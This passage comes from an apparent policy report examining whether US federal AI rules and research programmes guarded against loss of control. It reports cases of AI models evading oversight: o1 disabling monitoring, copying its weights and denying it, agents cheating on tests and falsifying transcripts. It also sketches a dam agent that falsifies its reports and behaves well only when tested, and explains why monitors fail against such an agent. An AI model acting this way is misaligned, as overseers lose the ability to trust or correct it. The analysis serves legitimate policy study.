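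The announcement does not mention loss of control, autonomy or self-replication. "Emerging AI risks" could include all three, but it could equally refer to fake videos, which the same sentence addresses more directly. A day later, NIST (2023) invited companies and researchers to join a consortium supporting the institute. NIST said the consortium's purpose was to develop better methods for evaluating AI systems, to improve the technology's "safety and trustworthiness".

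AISI had no power to license models, demand access to them or stop their release. NIST develops measurements and standards but does not regulate AI companies, and the executive order did not change that. AISI could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with AISI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release.

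AISI also had little money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year, while the British government had given its own equivalent body an initial £100 million. On that budget, AISI had to choose its subjects carefully and could hardly have built a large programme around a danger that most officials thought distant.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for AISI on 21 May 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practices, and support the institutions and cooperation that safety would need. It wanted to address the lack of standard measurements for advanced AI and the immature state of testing methods.

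These are goals for a scientific body, and NIST's summary mentions no particular catastrophe, whether from weapons or from uncontrolled AI. Better measurement would help with any of them. The misuse guidance is stronger evidence of neglect than the vision, because there AISI named other dangers but left out loss of control.

NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* reported that Elizabeth Kelly would be the US AI Safety Institute's first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer. In April 2024 Raimondo added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had founded ARC, whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 for self-replication, an ability relevant to loss of control.

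In April 2023, a year before his appointment, Christiano published a blog post that put the chance of an eventual AI takeover at 22%, though he stressed that his numbers were rough. His job at AISI was to design and run tests of frontier models, which the Commerce Department's announcement said would focus on capabilities "of national security concern". That phrase could cover a model able to escape its developer, but it did not require anyone to test for one.

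### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI published its first major test results in November 2024, jointly with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The two institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. In December they published a similar joint report on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Each developer gave them access voluntarily, and the institutes ran separate tests designed to complement each other.

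Both reports cover three domains: biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The Claude report also covers a fourth, the model's safeguards against misuse, and finds that testers could get past them in most cases. Neither report has a domain for loss of control, deception or self-replication.

The testers compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. For o1 they used o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two sets of public tasks, the US institute obtained these average scores:

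| Task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving 40 cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

The cyber score is the share of challenges the model solved. The other score runs from 0%, if the AI made no improvement, to 100%, if it matched the best improvement people had made. Suppose a starting program labels 60% of pictures correctly and the best human version labels 90% correctly. If the scale is linear, an AI that raised the figure to 77% would score about 57%, because it would have gained 17 points where people gained 30.

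The UK institute used tasks it had developed privately. The upgraded Claude succeeded on 66% of the software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best comparison model, and on 47% of the general reasoning tasks, against 35%.

These scores are less precise than they look. The December comparison included the same upgraded Claude that had scored 57% at improving models in November, yet the best score among the comparison models was now 49%. The drop must have come from the software around the model, the choice of tasks or luck. A lead of one or two points therefore doesn't show which model was more capable.

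The institutes also acknowledged that they had worked for a short time with finite resources, and they warned readers not to take the findings as a judgement on whether a model was safe. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The US testers adjusted their prompts and helped the model recover from errors, but they thought a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests.

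The tests also came close to satisfying the national security memorandum's instruction to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, well before the deadline. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so that test counts only if the instruction is read generously to include tests done before the signing.

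The tests' content only partly matched the memorandum's concerns. The machine-learning tasks were relevant to its concern that models might automate the development of other dangerous models. Solving a hacking challenge unaided is some evidence that a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, but the challenges have known solutions and are usually much tidier than a real company's network.

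### What the software tests measured

In a machine-learning task of this kind, the AI system works as an agent. It receives code, an instruction to improve the result and a place to run programs. It reads the code, then repeatedly changes it, runs it and checks the outcome. The testers score the final version and do not guide each step.

This is a fair test of one part of autonomy. To do well, an agent has to break a vague goal into steps, notice when a step has failed and keep working without losing track. It would need the same abilities to stay out of human control for long. An agent that is good at improving AI models could also speed up AI development, leaving people less time to understand each new system.

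However, a perfectly obedient agent could get a perfect score, because improving the model was what the testers wanted. Nothing in the task set the agent's goal against its overseers' wishes or gave it anything to gain from hiding its work. The test therefore could not distinguish an agent that would disable its monitoring, given a reason, from one that never would.

To test whether an agent tends to evade control, testers have to create a conflict between its goal and its overseers' wishes. The result is still hard to interpret, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested or may be taking an instruction to pursue the goal too literally.

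Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI, was already running such experiments. It tested o1 before the model's release, and OpenAI described the findings in the o1 system card. When the researchers gave o1 a strong goal and led it to expect to be shut down for pursuing that goal, it tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism in about 5% of cases. When it found signs that a new model would replace it, it tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights in about 2% of cases. When questioned afterwards, it usually denied having done anything.

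Apollo's tests used artificial situations, so they do not show how often o1 would have behaved this way for ordinary customers. But they were evidence that a small private group could test a frontier model for evasion in December 2024. AISI could probably have done the same if it had chosen to, or it could have reported Apollo's results alongside its own.

There is still a good argument for testing capability first. A model's inclinations matter much less if it cannot plan a long task, run unfamiliar software or recover from its mistakes, because any attempt to escape would fail. In 2024 most models still got stuck on long tasks, so poor scores gave real reassurance. Capability was also easier to test than inclination, since testers did not have to guess what a model would do in circumstances it had never faced.

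That reassurance depends on testers getting the model's best performance. The trouble with o1's tool use shows how a test can underestimate a model by accident. A model could in principle also do badly on purpose, and a low score would then be a symptom of the problem the tests were supposed to rule out. Once models become capable, testers can no longer argue that they are safe because they lack the ability to cause harm.

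### From AISI to CAISI

AISI continued for a few months under the Trump administration, but Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he presented the new center as a partner for industry.

The center was to continue much of its predecessor's work, including developing voluntary guidelines, signing agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified tests of their models. According to Lutnick's statement, the tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had directed AISI to test for the same three risks and a fourth, system autonomy.

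Lutnick did not explain why autonomy was no longer listed. The words "such as" still allowed for it, and the memorandum remained formally in force for another year, so CAISI had one mandate that included autonomy and a newer one that did not mention it. The word "demonstrable" may matter more, because it gives an agency little reason to look for a danger nobody has yet demonstrated. It sets much the same standard as NIST's Generative AI Profile, which had required existing evidence.

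Unlike AISI, CAISI was also asked to assess AI systems from rival countries, including the possibility of "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system behave differently when it meets a particular trigger. Because the danger comes from a foreign developer planting the backdoor, this is a kind of misuse. But testing for backdoors is technically close to testing for loss of control, since in both cases testers have to find out whether a model that behaves well during testing would behave differently later.

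In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One part tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while doing a job for a user. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. The user of a hijacked agent loses control of it to the attacker, which is different from a system that nobody controls.

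CAISI's work on cheating was more closely related to loss of control. In late 2025 its staff described how AI agents had passed tests in ways the designers had not intended, for example by finding the answers to hacking challenges on the internet. The staff were mainly concerned that cheating makes scores unreliable, but they had also recorded models pursuing a goal by means that the people in charge had not wanted. A capability score alone would have counted this as success.

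In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. The request covered attacks on agents, deliberately planted flaws, and models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security because they exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue "misaligned objectives". The last category describes part of loss of control in computer security terms. Its inclusion goes further than either draft of the misuse guidance, which had excluded harm that no person intended.

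However, a request for information gathers opinions, and nobody has to act on the replies. On the four levels used to read these documents, the request treats misaligned agents as a subject of research. The memorandum's instruction to test autonomous behaviour was a tasking, but it ended with the memorandum in June 2026.

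## Did the rules for using AI in government and critical infrastructure guard against uncontrollable systems?

The Biden administration's rules for the government's own AI offered reasonable protection against systems that malfunction and officials who trust AI too much. They did little to guard against a system that hides its behaviour or resists shutdown. The rules kept people responsible for what an AI system did, and most of the rules assumed those people could switch it off.

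### The risks that M-24-10 covered

Outside national security, the main rule was memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It covers only risks from "any reliance on AI outputs" to inform, influence, decide or carry out agency decisions or actions.

The memorandum covers actions that AI takes with no human oversight, and even cases where a system "silently declines to take an action". It would probably apply if an AI agent opened a floodgate without permission. It fits much less well if an agent copies itself to another server or gives itself new permissions, because neither is a government agency's decision in any ordinary sense, and no official would have relied on the AI's output.

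OMB also listed seven factors that can cause or worsen the risks, including inaccurate or discriminatory outputs and the use of AI for tasks it does badly. Another factor is "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI", such as tricking a system into misclassifying an input. "Evasion" in M-24-10 means people getting past the AI, whereas in Executive Order 14110 it meant AI escaping human control.

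The memorandum's origins help explain this focus. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memorandum to a decade of work on AI and civil rights, through the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Friedler contributed to both the memorandum and the Blueprint. Congress had left room for a broader focus in a 2020 statute that required OMB to address bias and "any unintended consequences" of government AI, but Biden's order called for practices focused on uses affecting people's rights or safety.

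Many of the systems OMB had to cover were also very simple. One estimates veterans' health risks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Its estimates could be unfair to veterans, but the system could hardly escape human control.

### What agencies had to do

M-24-10 placed its strictest requirements on two categories of AI:

- **Safety-impacting AI** produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.
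- **Rights-impacting AI** is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affects their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.

OMB presumed that certain uses belonged in these categories. The safety list includes controlling the safety-critical functions of dams, power grids, nuclear reactors and similar systems, as well as the movement of robots and vehicles. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system after a documented risk assessment.

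These categories depend on what an AI system is used for, whereas the executive order defined dangerous models by their abilities. Classifying systems by use suits most government software, but a very capable agent that only scheduled meetings would probably fall outside both categories, even if it had access to an agency's network and was good at deceiving people.

For AI in either category, agencies had to:

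- assess its purpose, expected benefits, risks and possible ways of failing
- test it in conditions as close as possible to real use
- have someone outside its development review the documentation
- monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effects, with a human review at least once a year
- train its operators, including against automation bias
- identify the decisions it could not make without additional human oversight, and provide a fail-safe where people could not intervene immediately

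Rights-impacting AI had further requirements, including checks for discrimination and, where practicable, a way for people to appeal or opt out.

The practices on training and reserved decisions are a useful defence against the passive kind of loss of control. An agency that followed them would have to decide in advance where human judgement was necessary and train its staff to exercise it.

M-24-10 also required agencies, from 1 December 2024, to stop using any covered AI that did not follow the practices. If a system's risks became unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the system "as soon as is practicable". These requirements were much stronger than the executive order's reporting requirement for developers, which did not specify what should follow an alarming result. They were also easier to impose, because the government can tell its own agencies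 what to do.

OMB could give agencies up to an extra year to comply, and a chief AI officer could waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second reason is most likely to apply to the systems an agency depends on most, which are also the hardest to switch off. OMB acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, which leaves agencies to work out how to retire existing AI without significantly disrupting essential functions. The footnote addresses agencies' dependence on a system but not the possibility that the system might obstruct its own removal.

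### Whether anyone raised loss of control

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023 and received 208 written submissions. Its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), groups them into 27 topics. Loss of control is not one of the topics, and the discussion under them does not mention it.

Commenters worried about facial recognition, exemptions for national security, overuse of waivers, consultation with unions and the environmental impact of training large models. Several wanted OMB to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused to ban any, saying its practices already dealt with the concerns while allowing beneficial uses.

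The document is OMB's own summary, so it may omit comments that raised loss of control. The idea was already under public discussion. Biden had signed the order mentioning evasion of human control two days before the draft appeared, and the first AI Safety Summit was under way in Britain. Commenters evidently had other priorities, probably because they were thinking about the AI that agencies then used.

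The structure of the rules would also have made loss of control hard to add. When OMB decided whether to put a use of AI on its lists, it asked whether the use was "sufficiently discrete and concrete" for agencies to reduce its risks. Loss of control is a way many different uses could go wrong, so it would not have belonged on a list of uses.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to require agencies to stop using non-compliant AI, and OMB responded by citing the statutes behind the memorandum. Other commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' funding conditional on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that, so enforcement depended on its ordinary oversight of agencies.

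### Purchased systems

M-24-10 applied to AI that agencies bought, but it only recommended terms for their contracts. For generative AI, it encouraged agencies to require test results from vendors, including red-teaming for "deceptive outputs". That phrase would cover a model lying to its operator, but OMB probably meant something closer to convincing fake news, since the memo lists the phrase alongside misleading and inflammatory outputs.

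In September 2024, OMB issued a separate memorandum on procurement, M-24-18. Friedler and Selbst quote its instruction that agencies "must ensure" their AI acquisitions comply with M-24-10's risk management requirements if the AI affects rights or safety. This gave agencies a reason to address compliance before signing a contract, when they had the most influence over a vendor. But the instruction only applied M-24-10's existing practices to procurement and didn't add a defence against deception.

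Buying a system can also make it harder to inspect. Under M-24-10, an agency without access to a vendor's code, model or data could test the system by sending it queries and observing the answers. This is a reasonable way to find errors, but it is poorly suited to detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### An AI agent at a dam

Suppose a federal agency puts an AI agent in charge of a dam. The agent reads the water level and the weather forecast, then sets the turbines and the spillway gates, which release water when the reservoir is too full. OMB would presume the agent is safety-impacting, so all the general practices would apply.

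In the first case, ice jams the main sensor. The reading stays the same while the reservoir rises, so the agent keeps the gates shut. M-24-10 gives the agency several chances to catch this. The impact assessment should identify sensor failure as a risk, testing can include false readings, and monitoring can compare the sensor with a second gauge. If everybody misses the problem, a fail-safe could open a gate once the water reaches a certain height. The staff can then take over the controls and stop using the agent until they fix it.

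In the second case, the agent deceives the staff. Its developer trained it to generate as much electricity as possible, and a fuller reservoir drives the turbines harder. Operators intervene whenever the level goes above the safety limit. The agent learns that they leave it alone if it reports a slightly lower level, and that it should report honestly during tests. A badly chosen goal and the ability to alter its reports are enough to cause this, even if the agent has no hostility towards people.

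| Practice | Jammed sensor | Agent that falsifies its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Should identify the risk | Helps only if someone considers deception |
| Realistic testing | Shows how the agent handles bad readings | Fails if the agent recognises the test |
| Independent review | Can spot a missing test | Relies on the same misleading results |
| Monitoring | Finds a mismatch between gauges | Fails if the agent controls the data |
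| Human approval | Operator can question an odd decision | Operator approves it on false information |
| Fail-safe | Opens a gate at a set height | Works only if the agent cannot disable it |
| Duty to stop | Staff switch to manual control | Nobody knows there is a reason to stop |

The practices fail in the second case mostly because they depend on honest information. An operator may approve and be fully accountable for every gate movement, yet have no real control over the water level.

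The agency could solve much of this with ordinary engineering. A gauge that the agent cannot alter would expose a false report, and a float that opens a gate mechanically would work whatever the agent did. M-24-10 allows such measures and arguably encourages them, since it requires a fail-safe to be "appropriate" and to minimise the risk of significant harm. But it does not require the fail-safe or the monitoring data to be beyond the agent's reach. It requires only that the reviewer be independent, meaning not directly involved in developing the system.

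The memorandum left general computer security to other federal policies. Those policies might stop an AI agent from editing the logs or reaching the fail-safe if the people applying them thought of the agent as a possible intruder.

Most officials would have found the second case far-fetched in March 2024. It seems less so since the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts.

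If a private company owned the dam, M-24-10 would not apply. The company could turn to the voluntary guidelines for critical infrastructure that the Department of Homeland Security published in April 2024 under Biden's order. The guidelines divided the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The jammed sensor clearly belongs in the third group. The deceptive agent would have to go there too, although in a narrow sense it works well, since it produces the extra electricity its developer trained it to produce.

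### The rules for national security

M-24-10 did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. For those systems, section 4.2(c) of Biden's October 2024 memorandum (which President Trump replaced in June 2026 with NSPM-11) told agencies to monitor, assess and mitigate risks from their own AI, and named nine:

1. danger to physical safety
2. harm to privacy
3. discrimination and bias
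4. inappropriate use by operators who do not understand a system
5. lack of transparency
6. lack of accountability
7. data spillage, in which a system reveals its training data
8. poor performance
9. deliberate manipulation and misuse

Autonomy is not on the list, although section 3.3 of the same memorandum included it in tests of companies' models. The list is not exhaustive, and an uncontrollable system would often endanger physical safety, which is on it. But the item on poor performance covers failures caused by inadequate training, use outside a system's intended scope and bad integration with human work, not a system that performs well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

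The detailed rules were in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which the administration released with the memorandum. It prohibited nine uses of AI. Most of these prohibitions protected people's rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their right to free speech. Liang notes in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024) that agencies could not obtain waivers for the prohibited uses.

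The last prohibition bars agencies from using AI with the "intent or purpose" of removing human involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

This is the clearest demand for human control in any of these rules, but it restricts the people who design the nuclear command system. Because of the words "intent or purpose," an agency would break the rule by deliberately replacing an officer with an AI system, but might not break it if the officer stayed and came to approve whatever the system recommended.

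The word "informing" strengthens the rule by keeping people involved in preparing the information as well as in carrying out the order. The rule does not ban AI from that work, so if an AI system gave a false warning of incoming missiles, the people involved would have to recognise the mistake, perhaps within minutes.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle when they met in Lima. Like the one in the framework, this commitment was about who decides to use nuclear weapons. It did not address whether people could keep control of a powerful AI system in general.

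The framework comes closest to addressing self-replication in its list of "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they followed minimum practices. One such use is operating malicious software designed to let AI write or rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended operation, "spread autonomously", or damage critical infrastructure. The framework regulated such software but did not ban it, so a government cyber weapon of this kind remained possible.

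The minimum practices resemble those in M-24-10, with testing, monitoring, trained operators and human oversight, but they are weaker in two respects. The framework does not require a fail-safe, and it directs agencies to mitigate new risks "as appropriate" but, unlike M-24-10, does not direct them to stop using a system whose risks remain unacceptable. Chief AI officers could also waive a practice for up to a year at a time, including when following it would cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security". In a statement that Liang quotes, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy largely let agencies "decide for themselves" how to reduce the risks.

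For autonomous weapons, the framework defers to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration had updated in January 2023. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon must also stop an attack, or get further input from an operator, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

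These provisions address control more directly than M-24-10 does, because they require designers to plan for unintended behaviour and provide a way to stop it. They would be valuable against a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank. If a system conceals what it is doing, however, they have much the same weakness as the rules for the dam. An operator has to notice the behaviour before deactivating the weapon, and the rule about breaking off an attack relies partly on the weapon's own software to detect that it has exceeded its limits.

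### What survived under Trump

OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, about four months after agencies' deadline for following its practices. The new memorandum, M-25-21 (AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025), merges safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". An agent that controlled a dam would still count as high-impact, because the definition includes critical infrastructure and public safety.

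OMB kept most of the safeguards. It still requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review, monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. An agency must still "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply. Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes, which mainly reduced the attention to bias and equity. Friedler worked on the original and so has some stake in that judgement, but the two texts support it on these practices.

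M-25-21 loosened the requirement for fail-safes, which matters for control. M-24-10 had required agencies to provide a fail-safe when people could not practicably intervene at once, whereas M-25-21 requires one "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that had never fitted independent fail-safes to its dams could argue that it does not have to add them. OMB also dropped the instruction to identify decisions that AI may not make without additional human oversight, and asked only for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases".

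The new text is slightly better on monitoring, which must be able to detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes to a system after deployment. M-24-10 had used this wording only about discrimination. An agency that took the requirement seriously might look for behaviour nobody had predicted, though it would still need data that the system could not falsify.

M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices to these pilots where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to try new technology, but during an AI agent's first months at a dam, the operators know least about how it behaves.

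Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following the new practices. A new procurement memorandum, M-25-22, requires contracts to ensure compliance with the practices for high-impact AI, much as M-24-18 had done for the earlier categories. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must still report each high-impact use individually, so OMB should at least learn about uses such as an AI agent running a dam.

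## Was loss of control a subject of federal research?

Loss of control was on the federal research agenda, but little of the money went to it. The government's AI research plans mentioned self-modifying AI in both 2016 and 2023, and the earlier plan gave researchers more guidance. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, set aside $20 million for safe learning systems, and most of the early awards funded work on making robots, vehicles and power grids reliable. The State Department hired a small firm that produced the most alarming account of loss of control, but declined to endorse the firm's conclusions.

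### The research plans of 2016 and 2023

NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the federal programme for coordinating computing research published in 2016, has a short passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Its drafters thought that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. They called for research on four things:

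- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- confinement strategies, which stop a system from getting out while people are evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably survive a system's changes to itself

This is recognisably a programme of research on loss of control. The item on confinement proved especially relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them during an internal evaluation. The same chapter warns that the goals programmers give a system may not match the ones they intended. It also observes that people tend to trust systems that are "recoverable", meaning the user can take back control when desired.

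In 2016, the government wanted to study the danger but not to make policy about it. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, quotes a companion White House report. That report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right near- and medium-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government could best prepare by tackling present problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

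The argument works only if solutions to present problems also help prevent loss of control. Some do, such as better computer security. But a privacy rule does nothing to confine a system that is trying to escape, and most methods for catching errors assume that the system is not hiding them.

The Biden administration's edition of the plan appeared in May 2023, two months before the first voluntary commitments. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or other means. Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The plan mentions this risk in the last paragraph of "Building Safe AI", a passage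 in the fourth of its nine strategies.

The newer edition uses the word "existential", which is much stronger than anything in the 2016 passage, but it offers less guidance. Its safety chapter contains none of the four lines of research, and the paragraph ends with the statement that the long-term risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research".

The sentence is also not clearly about loss of control. It mentions self-modification as a possible route to general intelligence but does not explain how such a system would endanger humanity. Readers who know the subject will probably think of a system that escapes its makers' control, but the wording also covers a dictator with a very powerful and obedient AI.

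The same paragraph also lists a risk more closely related to loss of control, "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet a numerical target while avoiding the task its designers had in mind. The drafters classed this as a long-term risk, which was odd because it doesn't require general intelligence. By late 2025, CAISI staff were describing AI agents that cheated on tests.

A research plan of this kind commits agencies to very little. The 2023 edition exists to "coordinate and focus" federal research spending, and its paragraph on long-term risks names no agency, sum or deadline. Any obligation came from an executive order, which had told agencies to prioritise AI research in their annual budgets, according to the covering letter to the previous edition, the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). The 2019 plan highlighted the main priorities. An official who wanted to fund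 work on self-modifying AI in 2023 could have cited the 2023 plan in support, but no official had to fund such work.

### What the National Science Foundation paid for

The main federal programme on AI safety research opened in February 2023, three months before the new plan, so the plan cannot have caused it. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million a year for two years, with about nine awards expected each year. The annual sum equalled AISI's maximum budget for 2024.

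Some of the money was private. NSF's partners were the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. If the $20 million included that grant, private donors paid for a quarter of the programme.

The NSF call left room for research on loss of control. The undesirable behaviours it listed included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes an AI system that pursues the wrong goal well. The call also invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. It excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, whereas AISI's later guidance covered only deliberate misuse.

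Other rules favoured more traditional engineering. Applicants had to define safety precisely, state their assumptions about the environment and show how they would validate their methods. A researcher can write "the car stays in its lane" as a mathematical condition and test it on a simulated road, but "the model never misleads its overseers" is much harder to express mathematically, let alone prove. The largest awards were $1.5 million over four years, enough for a university team but far too little to train a frontier model.

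The first awards came to $10.9 million across 11 projects, according to NSF. They included:

- **Princeton:** a supervisor that continuously watches autonomous robots, such as self-driving cars, and intervenes to keep them safe
- **University of Virginia:** a way to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations, then fix the failures
- **Virginia Tech and Berkeley:** safer learning systems for power networks during unexpected events
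- **UCLA and the University of Illinois:** algorithms that check whether AI programs obey safety constraints as they generate sequences, with alignment to human values among the hoped-for benefits
- **Harvard:** mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, "near and long term"

Harvard's project comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it covers the long term and aims to build lasting checks and fail-safes. But none of the 11 descriptions mentions a system that deceives people, evades monitoring or resists shutdown. Each description is only a sentence or two long, so some of the research may have addressed these behaviors.

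Another award under the programme funded safety research that had little to do with control. It went to two Illinois researchers working to improve large language models. Siebel School's *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* reports that they defined unsafe operation as producing false, inconsistent or harmful information. One of their examples was a reliability problem, in which a model gives a patient false information that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

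The programme's researchers and invited colleagues from neighbouring fields met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur. The workshop report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), explains that the safety of autonomous systems, particularly in control and robotics, had prompted the programme, and that most of the funded investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machinery.

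In control theory, a controller is the part that steers a machine, and researchers try to prove that it will keep the machine within safe limits. The workshop report gives the example of a small drone that must not hit the ceiling. The controller may be badly designed or meet conditions nobody foresaw, but it is not trying to defeat the people who built it.

Participants divided safety into keeping a system in safe states, resisting adversaries, and being safe for (and understandable to) the people around it. A system that works against its own overseers does not clearly fit any of these. Participants came closest to the subject when they said that a model which gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. If read broadly, that would include a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test, but they were discussing transparency. They also identified language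 models that work autonomously for long periods as a new frontier, but mostly asked how outsiders might attack them.

On this evidence, little if any of the programme's money directly funded research on systems that resist control. The work could still help indirectly. A supervisor like Princeton's might stop an AI agent that was falsifying its reports, provided the agent could not tamper with the supervisor or its sensors. Someone would have to design that protection, though, and researchers in this field usually assume that the machine is fallible rather than uncooperative.

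### Other federal programmes

NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets American researchers study the internal computations of large language models, which academics could not otherwise do at that scale. NSF described the aim as understanding how these models work and how they may affect society. It did not present the grant as a defence against loss of control. The platform may still be more relevant to that problem than most of the robotics projects, because studying a model's internal computations might reveal that it behaves well only when it is being tested.

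The defence programme closest to research on loss of control was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's "Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception", which the 2023 research plan praises for its virtual testbed, toolbox and benchmarking data. Despite its name, the programme was about people deceiving AI systems, for example by altering an image so that a system misreads it, and not about AI deceiving people.

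The Energy Department's evaluation tools under Executive Order 14110 did not fill the gap either, because they did not have to cover autonomy.

### Section 3.3(h) of the 2024 memorandum

In section 3.3(h) of the October 2024 national security memorandum, the Biden administration went beyond the research plans by instructing eight named agencies, including NSF, the Pentagon and the Energy Department, to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness". It would be hard to show that an agency had disobeyed, because the instruction applies only "as appropriate" and the section sets no deadline or budget.

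The work "may include" six subjects:

1. interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
2. formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification
3. technologies that protect privacy
4. ways to address risks to civil liberties and human rights
5. interaction between people and AI
6. the social and technical effects of detecting and labelling synthetic content

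Interpretability and formal methods could both help keep AI under control. A proof might show, for instance, that the software enclosing an AI agent gives it no route to the internet. Proving things about the agent itself is much harder. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification has serious trouble with large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Honesty is presumably one such property.

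The section did not connect either method to loss of control. It explained only its last example at any length, mentioning misleading videos and non-consensual intimate images. An agency could have complied with the section by spending its entire safety budget on labelling fake videos.

An agency could equally have spent the money on research into AI that evades its operators, since the memorandum's definition of safety includes reducing harm from unintended behaviour. A second instruction tells the same agencies to prioritise research on the security, robustness and reliability "of AI systems and controls", where "controls" most likely means technical safeguards in general. The same paragraph of the memorandum contains the section's only compulsory topic, the vulnerabilities that AI might create in critical infrastructure.

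Section 3.3(h) therefore permitted research on loss of control without asking for it. The instruction lapsed with the memorandum in June 2026.

### The Gladstone AI report

The State Department paid for *Defense in Depth*, a March 2024 report by Gladstone AI staff that treated loss of control as one of the two main dangers of advanced AI. The other was "weaponization", people's use of AI for biological, chemical or cyber attacks and similar purposes. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone AI as a four-person firm that wrote such reports and briefed officials on AI safety.

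TIME reports that Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall of Gladstone briefed a State Department bureau before it invited bids for a report in October 2022. The bureau wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000 according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

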